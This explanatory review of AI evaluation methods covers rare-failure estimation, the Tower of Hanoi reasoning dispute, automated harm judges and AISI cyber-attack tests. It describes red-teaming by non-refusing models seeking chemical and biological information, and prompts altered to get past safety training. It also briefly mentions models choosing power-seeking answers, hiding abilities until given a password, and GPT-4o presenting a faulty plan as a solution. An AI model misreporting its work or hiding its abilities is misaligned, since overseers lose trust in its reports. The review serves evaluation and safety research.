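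This works badly if the altered, unsafe model is too different from the original, because a few replies with large weights can then dominate the estimate. The researchers therefore blended the two models, or let the unsafe one start a reply and the original finish it. A program used a tenth of the questions to choose the best combination.

The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The researchers could check the estimates only for questions on which ordinary sampling had found at least one harmful reply. Their smaller estimates, one of which is 5 × 10⁻¹², are reliable only if the method still works at probabilities far below those they could check.

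The estimates also changed when Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions more likely to elicit harmful replies. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, Phi-4's chance of a harmful reply was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the most successful rewording. An evaluator who had tested only the original would have underestimated the risk for a user who happened to choose that rewording by a factor of about 200,000.

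Pernice and Aranguri (2026), in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, mix the original model with a version that no longer refuses requests, then measure how often several mixtures comply with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly along a straight line as the share of the original rises, so they extend the line to the unmixed original to estimate how often it complies.

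One test of this method used requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused in all 100 attempts. The task was to identify which of them the model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts. The method did as well as ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer replies, and it did better than a simple form of reweighting. This comparison measures how well a method separates the two groups of requests, so it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate.

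Any method that uses an unsafe model can miss failures that only the original model has. A reader commenting on *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* gave the example of a model that sometimes insults users with one word, while its less safe version usually uses another. Mixing in the less safe version makes only the second word more common. The extrapolation would then estimate how often the original model uses the second word and miss the insult it actually uses.

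### Extrapolating from near misses

An evaluator forecasting a model's behavior after release has to account for queries that nobody has asked yet. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the elicitation probability of each test query, which is the probability that the query produces the behavior in question. Queries that get only refusals in a small test can differ greatly in this probability, and a list of refusals does not show those differences.

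Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 queries and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 10⁻⁴ and the tenth highest is 10⁻⁶. One query in 100 reaches at least 10⁻⁶, so that is roughly the level to expect from the best of 100 queries. Likewise, 10⁻⁴ is roughly the level to expect from the best of 1,000. With ten times as many queries, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, or by a third. If it keeps shrinking by a third with each tenfold increase, the forecasts are as follows:

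| Queries | Exponent | Forecast of the highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (tested) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | about 1 in 15 |

The real method uses the ten highest probabilities instead of two. It converts each probability p into a score ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the small values. If S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ, the method assumes that for high scores

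log S(ψ) = aψ + b

and finds a and b by fitting a line to the ten points. The forecast for n queries is the score that one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back into a probability.

The straight-line assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events. For a wide range of distributions, the largest values in a big sample follow one of three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. In one of these, the Gumbel pattern, log S is close to a straight line at the top end. Jones and colleagues expect this pattern partly because taking the best of more and more queries is a kind of optimization, like training, and a model's errors shrink along a similar curve as training continues. The analogy is suggestive at best, so the case for the method depends on how accurate its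 forecasts were.

Most of their tests used automated red teaming. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet trained to be helpful without refusing wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, all meant to extract a particular piece of information. The researchers used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the results for up to 90,000, or 500,000 in one case. They compared the method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts the average errors, which the paper gives as powers of ten, into factors.

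| What they forecast | Typical error, tail method | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability among the queries | factor of 47 | factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply per query | factor of 19 | factor of 330 |

The average error was a factor of 47, but the probabilities spanned dozens of orders of magnitude, and a few very bad forecasts can raise the average a lot. The forecast of the highest probability was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for forecasts made with the bell curve.

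These probabilities were for one exact sentence, because a model can calculate that in a single step. A harmful answer can take many other forms, so the researchers also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, sampling real replies and checking them for a key piece of information. In this test, the method's estimates of the highest probability were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with about 3 when assuming that the worst query in the test would remain the worst. When no test query worked more than half the time but a later one did, the method predicted this 75% of the time.

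The method also worked on queries that weren't attacks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 100,000 sets of instructions for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. The researchers forecast how likely the worst set was to make the same model choose a power-seeking or self-protective answer to a multiple-choice question. The forecasts were typically off by about 14%. Many of these probabilities were already high, and a multiple-choice answer may not reflect what a model would do in a real task.

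A red team can use the forecasts to plan its search. In another experiment, the choice was between a cheap model that could write many attacks and an expensive one that could write fewer but better attacks. Choosing the option with the better forecast was right 63% of the time, against 54% for always choosing the model that was more often better. When the two options' results differed more than 100-fold, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

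The forecast extrapolates a long way from only ten points, so changing one of them can move it a lot. In the worked example, the forecast reaches an elicitation probability of 50% at about 2.4 billion queries. If the tenth-highest probability had been 4.6 in a million instead of one in a million, the exponent would shrink by a quarter instead of a third with each tenfold increase in queries, and the forecast would not reach 50% until about a trillion queries. Jones and colleagues suggest that their method could extend to billions of queries, but they tested it only up to about a thousand times the original sample size.

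### A kind of failure missing from the sample

In *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) worked out mathematically when such forecasts are too high or too low. They split the error of the forecast for the worst case into several parts.

One part of the error comes from fitting a line to a few top scores. On average, this makes the forecast too high for nearly any settings an evaluator would choose, including fitting ten points and extrapolating a hundredfold. This is consistent with the results of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were too high more often than too low, which is the better kind of error in a safety test.

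Another part of the error comes from the shape of the curve. The overestimate grows if very high scores become rare faster than a straight line implies, and shrinks if they become rare more slowly. Schwarzer and Niekum looked at several measures on real ChatGPT conversations, such as the toxicity of a reply, and found that the curves differed so much between measures that no single correction would have suited them all.

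Extrapolating from a test is dangerous when a rare kind of input causes much worse failures than any in the test. If such inputs make up 0.15% of use, a sample of 100 has an 86% chance of containing none. In that case, the evaluator fits a line to ordinary inputs alone and sees no sign of the worse failures. A later set of 2,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one of the rare inputs.

The researchers built an example of this with a small language model that had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were hand-written tricks, and a few were strings that a program had optimized to extract the password. In one illustration, the forecast from the line was a 35% chance that the worst prompt would get the password, but the actual chance was 93%.

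A proposed remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. During training, a program repeatedly splits a pool of prompts at random into a small test set and a larger "deployment" set. It uses the test set to forecast the worst results in the deployment set, then adjusts the model to reduce the forecast's error.

Without further constraints, this training can make the model worse. In the password illustration, the forecast and actual risks of a leak on the worst prompt were both 98% after training. The model had become more predictable by leaking the password more reliably. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked every adjustment that would raise the risk on any prompt, which left fixing the underestimated failures as the main way to improve the forecast.

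With that constraint, the new training cut the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 for passwords the model hadn't seen in training, compared with less than 20 for ordinary training against leaks. Both kinds of training made leaks extremely unlikely, but the new one changed the model's behaviour in ordinary chats far less. In a second experiment, with a program steering around traps on a small grid, the new training and ordinary training improved forecasts about equally, by factors of 14 and 15. After a further statistical correction, the factors were 52 for the new training and 26 for ordinary training.

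The remedy looks promising for kinds of failure that developers already know about. The passwords were new to the model, but the training pool contained the same two kinds of prompt as the final test, so the experiment doesn't show that the training would help with a rare kind of failure missing from the pool. The language model was also tiny by current standards, with 0.6 billion parameters, although a small trial with an 8-billion-parameter model had a similar result.

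### What evaluators need to know about use

The methods need very different information about what users send.

| Method | What the evaluator must know about use | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting kinds of input | How often each kind occurs | Kinds left out of the test |
| Hostile traffic (Feng and colleagues) | How likely every manoeuvre is in normal traffic | Anything missing from the simulator |
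| Made-up inputs (Wu and Hilton) | The exact rule that generates the inputs | Failing inputs that the search doesn't find |
| Reweighting replies (Angell and colleagues) | Nothing, for a single question | Harmful replies that the unsafe version rarely gives |
| Extrapolating the tail (Jones and colleagues) | A random sample of queries, and how many will follow | Kinds of query too rare for the sample |

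Extrapolation requires less information than reweighting inputs, because the evaluator needs a representative sample of queries but doesn't need to know how common each kind is. A company that replays real conversations, as OpenAI does, already has such a sample, but outsiders usually don't. The red-team queries that Jones and colleagues used are representative only of the program that wrote them, so their forecasts estimate what that program would find with more attempts. Attackers who keep trying will change their methods, and ordinary users send entirely different queries.

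Reweighting replies gives the risk for only one question in one wording. To turn that into a number of failures per day, the evaluator has to know what users send. This means estimating the risk for a sample of real messages and taking the average. A few dangerous messages may account for most of that average, and a modest sample can easily contain none of them. Angell and colleagues did not try this with real users' messages but suggest it as future work.

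Forecasts based on extreme value theory accurately predicted the worst result among new queries. But the 7,725 rewordings were divided at random, so the test portion typically included seven or eight versions of each question in the "unseen" portion. The unseen portion was also only 2.3 times as large as the test portion. This was a much easier task than forecasting the worst result among a million messages from strangers.

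Grading errors can overwhelm any of these estimates for language models. Suppose a model gives a harmful reply once in ten million times, and the grading program wrongly flags one in 10,000 harmless replies. In a plain sample, the model will appear to give harmful replies about a thousand times as often as it does. People can catch these mistakes by reading the flagged replies, since there won't be many. Harmful replies that the grader missed are much harder to find, because they are scattered among millions of harmless ones.

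## How can a failure caused by the test be told from a real one?

An evaluator who suspects that the test caused a failure can fix the part that looks faulty and run the model again. If the model now succeeds, the test probably caused the failure. But a test can have several faults at once, and a fix can make the task easier as well as fairer.

Common faults in tests include puzzles with no solution, ambiguous instructions, limits on the length of answers, missing tools and bad grading. A result that is right about one model can also fail to hold for its successors. A 2025 dispute over a paper from Apple involved most of these problems, and researchers have since tried many of the fixes that critics proposed.

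### Four puzzles and a collapse

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which are language models that write out long working before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces:

- Tower of Hanoi: move n disks from one peg to another, one at a time, with one spare peg and never a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
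- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers on a line with a single empty space, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: get n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of lettered blocks into a given order, moving only the top blocks.

The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, each had 25 attempts at every puzzle size. A program checked every move, and an attempt counted as a failure if it contained one illegal move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew, and beyond some size each model solved almost none. Near that point the models also wrote out less reasoning, although they were well below their output limit. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

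They also gave the models a method for two of the puzzles, and it barely helped. This is more striking for the Tower of Hanoi, where the method determines every move, than for Checker Jumping. The Checker Jumping method was to try each possible move and back up after a dead end, so the model still had to find the solution.

### Lawsen's objections

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, argued that the design of the tests had caused these failures. (Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing.)

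The clearest fault was in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger groups, but six or more pairs can't all get across in a boat that size. The checking program would fail even a model that correctly replied that such a puzzle had no solution.

Blocks World had a smaller fault. The instructions required the fewest possible moves, but the program accepted any valid solution. Finding the shortest solution is much harder than finding a reasonably short one, so a model that followed the instructions did more work than it needed to.

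Lawsen's other main objection was that for larger puzzles, the full list of moves was too long for the models to write. A 15-disk Tower of Hanoi takes 32,767 moves at about ten tokens each, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write only 64,000 tokens. Lawsen estimated that the list stops fitting at 12 or 13 disks. But most of the models had collapsed before nine disks, and even a nine-disk list takes only about 5,000 tokens. An earlier version of the comment put the limit at six or seven disks, which would have matched the collapse, but commenters pointed out that it wrongly assumed the models rewrote the whole list at every step.

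Lawsen acknowledged the gap and suggested that the models were choosing to stop early. In someone else's rerun of the test, a model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long".

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. They did very well, though Lawsen ran only a few trials. This shows that the models could state the famous method, but not that they could carry it out, because the computer running the program would make all the moves.

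### Failures on short, solvable puzzles

In a revised version of the paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the river crossings with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that the models had already failed on smaller puzzles. A crossing with three pairs takes 11 moves, and models made mistakes by the fourth. A tower with eight disks takes 255 moves, and the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50. Running out of space or stopping early can't explain an illegal move at that point.

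The researchers also tested whether long answers were failing because of unlucky random token choices. They made DeepSeek-R1 always choose its most likely next token. This didn't postpone the collapse on any puzzle, and it lowered the success rate on the eight-disk tower, which had been 18.2% with random choices.

Lawsen's objections therefore explain the failures on the largest puzzles, but not where the collapse began. Other researchers changed the test in several ways to explain that.

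### Shorter answers, solvable crossings and Python

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, ten times at each setting. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, starting each new prompt from the position the model had reached. No single answer was long, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did even worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without making progress.

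The results on River Crossing were very different once the researchers used only solvable puzzles. The model got 100 pairs across in a four-person boat. This is easier than it sounds, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across, which takes 197 trips and never separates an actor from their agent. The model had the most trouble with five pairs in a three-person boat, a puzzle with very few solutions. It had little trouble with two-person boats, which Apple's researchers had used for the three-pair crossing, so the failures on that crossing seem to have been real but limited to certain models.

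Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, looked at what happens when a model can run code. Without Python, OpenAI's o4-mini failed a river-crossing puzzle with five pairs and a boat for three, and it sometimes declared solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved the same puzzle by writing a program to search through the possible moves. It then solved a puzzle with 20 pairs and a boat for four, after a simulation showed that its first plan didn't work. GPT-4o also had Python, but it ran a faulty plan for the 20-pair puzzle and presented the result as a solution. These few conversations are not enough to estimate a success rate.

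Shojaee and colleagues defend the ban on tools by comparing their test to a maths exam in which students must integrate by hand. The ban is reasonable if the aim is to study what a model can work out in text. But an evaluator who wants to know what someone could achieve with the model should allow Python, because that person would use it.

### Many small slips

The early mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi persisted when answers were shorter and when words were no longer chosen at random. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested whether mistakes also persist when models are given a simpler method. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 a rule that determines which disk to move at each step, and they numbered the disks in random order so that a memorized solution wouldn't work. The models had to write the first moves for a ten-disk tower, and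 their accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves required grew.

Both Lawsen and Khan and colleagues had pointed out that small error rates add up. If a model gets each move right with probability 0.9999, it has only a 44% chance of completing the 8,191 moves for 13 disks. That calculation treats slips as independent, and Raju and Netrapalli found that this assumption fits the data badly. They propose that small errors in how the model picks out the relevant earlier text build up together until one pushes it to a wrong token. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise level r and the number of directions q in which the model can plausibly go wrong. When q is 2, it reduces to

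accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

The table shows this for r = 0.0001, a value chosen for illustration. The middle column assumes independent slips at a rate that gives the same accuracy for 50 moves.

| Moves required | Accuracy with independent slips | Accuracy with accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98% | 98% |
| 100 | 96% | 63% |
| 200 | 93% | 22% |
| 400 | 86% | 6% |

Accuracy in the last column collapses even though nothing special happens at any particular length. The formula fitted most of the results from eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts, though it failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The fit shows that a sudden collapse isn't good evidence that a model has stopped reasoning, but a good fit with two adjustable numbers doesn't prove that the proposed mechanism is right.

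If the failure comes from accumulated slips, starting afresh at every move and checking each one should help. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues did this for 20 disks in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They asked for one move per query and repeated the query until one answer was k votes ahead of every other, discarding replies that showed signs of confusion, such as bad formatting. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, using a fairly small model that doesn't write out long reasoning.

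If each vote is right with probability p and there is only one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right and a move needs a lead of three votes to win, the voting picks a wrong move about once in a million moves, and the chance of finishing the puzzle is 34%. Requiring a lead of four raises that chance to 99%. The researchers divided up the task themselves, so the result shows that models can carry out a very long procedure with the right support, but not that they would organize the work this way on their own.

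Voting did not work on every puzzle. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave newer models, including GPT-5.2, the best strategy for each puzzle and asked for one move at a time. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini's error rate was at most 8% on any move. On Checker Jumping, the model got most moves right almost every time, but it got a few wrong more than half the time. On those few, extra votes make the right move less likely to win. If each vote has a 40% chance of being right, voting until one move leads by three votes picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to less than 2%.

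Different models had trouble with different moves, so the puzzle alone doesn't explain the difficulty. Pushkin and Abbé then had the models write the next eight moves whenever the votes disagreed, and combined predictions made from neighbouring positions. This raised o4-mini's success rate on the puzzle with 13 checkers a side from 0% with voting alone to 76%. Both o4-mini and GPT-5.2 were running at a low reasoning setting, so even the failures that voting didn't fix may be weak evidence of what either model can do at its best. OpenAI has since released several stronger models.

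So the models Apple tested did have a real weakness in carrying out long procedures in text without help. But the evidence for the broader conclusion that such models lack general problem-solving abilities now looks poor.

### Right answers marked wrong

Grading can create failures even when the task is fair. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) investigated the common complaint that small changes in a prompt's wording cause large changes in a model's score. They gave seven models up to six tests, each with 12 versions of the instructions, and compared two kinds of grading.

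The older scoring was mostly rigid. On multiple-choice tests, a program used only the probability the model gave each listed option. Under the new scoring, the model wrote an answer, and a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judged whether it meant the same as the correct one.

On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the small model Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the rigid method, depending on the wording. The standard deviation fell from 28 percentage points to half a point with the model judge, a drop of about 98%.

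Model rankings also became steadier. The table shows how closely they agreed from one wording to another, where 1 means the same order every time. The first three rows compare the same four models.

| Test | Rigid grading | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

MATH hardly changed because its grading program already recognized different ways of writing the same expression. A carefully written program can therefore work as well as a judge.

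Some sensitivity to wording was real. When people graded a sample of Gemma-2's answers to GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, only 52% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 wordings. Some wordings help on one question and hurt on another, so the average score can stay steady even when a user asking a single question would notice the answer change.

### Judges of harmful replies

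Hua and colleagues' judge had the correct answer to compare with, but safety evaluators often have no such answer when they ask a judge whether a reply is harmful. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges' verdicts with people's verdicts on replies from four open models. The replies were to harmful requests, most of them altered by an attack method to get past the models' safety training. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies, the judges often did little better than chance.

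These errors can make an attack look much more effective than it is. One method tries thousands of slightly altered prompts and keeps any reply that the judge labels harmful, which gives the judge thousands of chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, its success rate went from the highest of all the methods to the lowest after the researchers corrected for false alarms. The judges sometimes all made the same mistake, so agreement between them did not guarantee accuracy.

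The "coin flip" result applies only to replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. The sample therefore left out most of the obvious refusals. If a judge is right about all of 900 obvious refusals but only 55 of 100 doubtful replies, its overall accuracy is 95.5%, even though it is wrong about nearly half of the doubtful replies, which are the ones that matter.

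The labels also counted a reply as a successful attack if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. That makes sense for testing refusals, but an evaluator estimating dangerous capability needs to know whether the instructions work. Automated judges are a good replacement for rigid matching when there is a reliable answer key. On adversarial material without one, people should check a sample of the verdicts, including some of the replies that the judge passed as harmless.

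### Results that have gone out of date

Sometimes a fair test found a real failure, but in a model that is now obsolete. In 2017, Jia and Liang added a misleading sentence to passages in a reading test, and the systems of the time often took their answers from it. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman cites this result as one that researchers kept citing as though it described current systems. In Bowman's table, scores on the altered passages rise from about 40 out of 100 for a strong 2017 system to nearly 70 for a 2019 model. Scores on the unaltered passages rise only from about 80 to 90.

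The weakness shrank a lot between 2017 and 2019 but was not solved, since a gap of about 20 points remained. Citing the 2017 score in 2019 would have exaggerated the problem. The remedy is to rerun the test on a current model.

### METR's way of sorting failures

An evaluator of an AI agent may have hundreds of failed runs, too many to investigate each as thoroughly as researchers investigated the Tower of Hanoi failures. METR's 2024 guidelines suggest the quicker method of judging how easily someone could fix each failure.

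The evaluator starts with basic elicitation. The model gets training in following instructions and using tools, access to a command line, room to reason, and some way of handling tasks too long for it to read at once. The evaluator then runs it on a set of practice tasks, reads the transcripts and sorts the failures into three groups:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a refusal, a crash, or an answer submitted unchecked with plenty of token budget left.
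- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- Tradeoffs have an easy fix for one task that might cause trouble on others. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of budget.

Some failures fall between those caused by the test and real ones. When a model fails to solve the Tower of Hanoi "in the head", METR treats the failure as a tradeoff if the model could have written code instead, and as a real failure only if it had no alternative.

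METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct the mistake, as a way to recognize a spurious habit. The mistake should also recur and mostly go in the same direction. Always giving up too early is probably a bad habit, for example, but misjudging the budget in both directions may be a real limitation.

The evaluator fixes what they can on the practice tasks, then runs the model on a separate set of test tasks. If a spurious failure occurs on a test task, the evaluator can fix it and rerun the task, correct it by hand and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. Real failures stay in the score. The evaluator can either correct tradeoffs like spurious failures or try to fix them on the practice tasks and accept whatever remains.

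Misclassifying failures can make the score much too high or much too low. Suppose a model passes 40 of 100 tasks and the evaluator judges that 25 of the failures were caused by the test. Counting those 25 as successes gives a score of 65%. If only 10 of them would have succeeded after a repair, the correct score is 50%, so the estimate is 15 points too high. If the evaluator had instead counted all 25 as real failures, the score would have stayed at 40%, 10 points too low. Rerunning the repaired tasks avoids much of this guesswork, so it is better when there is time.

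METR also recommends checks on the evaluator. A reviewer should be able to read the reason for each failed run. Poor results on easy tasks suggest weak elicitation, and a score that drops after the evaluator excludes or reruns "spurious" cases suggests manipulation. Evaluators can also test whether their procedure finds an ability that a model has been trained to hide until it receives a password. When METR wrote the guidelines, it had not carried out a full evaluation this way or tested whether the three groups behave as described.

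### Four checks

These cases suggest a short sequence for a failure that matters enough to investigate.

1. Repair one suspected cause and leave the rest of the task alone. Asking for the Tower of Hanoi a few moves at a time shortened the answers but still required the model to make the moves. Asking for a program changed the task itself, so success said little about the original failure.

2. Rerun the original and the repaired version equally often. A model that succeeds 30% of the time has a 66% chance of at least one success in three tries, so an evaluator who reruns only the repaired version may credit a useless repair. It also helps to include tasks that the model passed before, in case the repair breaks something.

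3. Give people the same instructions, tools and limits. If capable people misread the question or find no solution, the item is probably faulty, as anyone who tried to take six pairs across in a boat for three would have discovered. People's success is weaker evidence that the item is fair to a model, because they may rely on information that the model doesn't have. Nor does their failure always excuse the model. Most people would probably slip somewhere in 1,023 moves written out by hand, but a user who needs all 1,023 would still have a wrong answer.

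4. Try the repair on fresh items that played no part in designing it. Otherwise the evaluator may only have found a prompt that suits a few questions. New items also guard against memorized answers, which is why Raju and Netrapalli renumbered the disks.

If a repair removes the failure on fresh items, the evaluator should not count the failure as a lack of ability. It still counts towards the failure rate of any product that lacks the repair, such as a chatbot that can't run code. If the failure persists, that is some evidence of a real limit, but a repair that no one has tried might still remove it. Failures on the Checker Jumping puzzle persisted after researchers tried a supplied strategy, single-move queries and voting, but disappeared when the models looked eight moves ahead.

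## How far do weak tests understate dangerous capabilities?

In cybersecurity, a small token budget or poor tools can make a model look several times less capable than it is. The gap is harder to measure in biology, where the largest trials have tested a model together with an untrained user. Tests can also overstate capability, because a model may pass by cheating.

### Hacking with a bigger budget

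The most detailed measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In its shorter hacking tasks, an agent has to exploit a security weakness in a self-contained computer system to find a hidden string of characters, called a flag. A program checks the flag, so there is little risk of marking a right answer wrong.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, describes tests in which agents could use up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. The security company Irregular ran a similar experiment on its own tasks, allowing up to 1,000 turns instead of limiting tokens, and also found that higher limits produced more successes. Recent models benefited from budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically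 allowed, and gained more from the increase than older models did.

The extra tokens are cheap for an attacker. With the 50-million-token limit, an attempt cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Evaluators pay far more in total because they have to run many tasks several times each.

Success rates rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens, and the same gain after that would take another 100 million. Evaluators therefore have to stop at some point, even if the score is still rising.

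Irregular suggests looking at the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten attempts at $1 each all fail, ten at $10 produce four successes, and ten at $30 produce five. The cost per success is $25 with the $10 budget and $60 with the $30 budget, so the $10 budget gives the best value. But an evaluator worried about a well-funded attacker should also care about the fifth success, since $60 per success would hardly deter such an attacker.

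AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tests seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on two simulated networks. One involves a 32-step attack on a company, and the other a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. Raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The person running the agent needed no particular technical skill.

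Newer models made an even bigger difference. With ten million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps on the company network, and Opus 4.6, released 18 months later, completed 9.8. The best single run reached step 22. On the industrial network, the most recent models still averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

Those results soon went out of date. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed the company attack in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed the company attack in 3 of 10. Both networks are small and undefended, and the agents start with access to them, so these successes don't show that a model could break into a well-defended company.

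### Why a fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI summarizes the results on its shorter tasks as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the horizon for the best models was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

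The token budget matters so much because longer tasks need more tokens. For 78 of its hacking tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve each one. That minimum rose roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take.

Suppose an agent needs 1.5 million tokens for each hour of an expert's work. A one-hour task fits into a budget of 2.5 million tokens. A ten-hour task needs 15 million, so the test stops the agent a sixth of the way through and records a failure. In the results, this looks the same as a failure by a model that could not do the task at any budget. Raising the budget to 50 million makes no difference to the one-hour task, but it lets the agent finish the ten-hour one.

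The simulated company network fits this pattern. AISI now estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it, up from an earlier estimate of 14. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

There are exceptions, because the time a task takes a person is only a rough guide to how hard it is for a model. AISI has six short-form hacking tasks that it expects to take an expert eight hours or more. It found that GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time with a limit of just 2.5 million tokens, and solved the sixth every time without the limit. Mythos Preview solved all six under the limit.

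Six tasks are also too few to estimate a horizon of many hours precisely. The longest task in the collection was 12 hours when AISI published those results, so the 14-hour figure probably comes from extending a fitted curve beyond the tasks the models attempted. The large increase from 2 hours is more trustworthy than the exact figure of 14.

The budget also affects how fast the technology seems to be improving. For models released over the past year, AISI's trend line was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months. A trend 60% steeper than that would double them about every 2.9 months. (This is only an illustration, because the 4.7 months comes from a longer period, starting in late 2024.)

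Tests with a small inference budget hide progress because newer models are better at using a large one. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the improvement down by task. Newer models solved tasks that older ones had never reliably solved, and they succeeded more consistently on most kinds of task. They used fewer tokens per solved task on only some of the tests. If the improvement had come mainly from this efficiency, tests with a small budget would have shown it clearly.

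AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens when it measures their time horizons, although it knows this is too few to show what current models can do. The limit makes old and new results comparable. Without it, the newest models succeed so often on these tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Keeping the limit is reasonable as long as readers use the results to compare models and not as estimates of the most a model can do.

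### Where more tokens did not help

Larger budgets don't raise every score. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests outside cybersecurity, with five attempts at each task in each version of the experiment. The table compares results at the largest budget evaluators commonly use with results at a larger one.

| Test | Common budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
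|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two tests varied a lot between models, and the researchers used only 12 FrontierMath problems. The gains on the two software tests are small because evaluators already use large token budgets for them. AISI reports an improvement of about 25% on those tests when the budget rises from one million to ten million tokens.

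HealthBench is an exception. Its score hardly changed when the token budget grew more than 600-fold, and all six models had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens.

AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work. An agent that writes attack code can run it, see that it fails and try something else. A model giving medical advice has no patient to observe, so thinking for longer doesn't show it whether its advice was right. This explanation seems plausible, although the experiment didn't test it directly. McFadyen and colleagues also note that the models might perform better with a different set-up.

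On HealthBench, the share of conversations above a set score rose by 14 percentage points when models could submit several answers and the researchers counted the best. Most of that gain came within three submissions.

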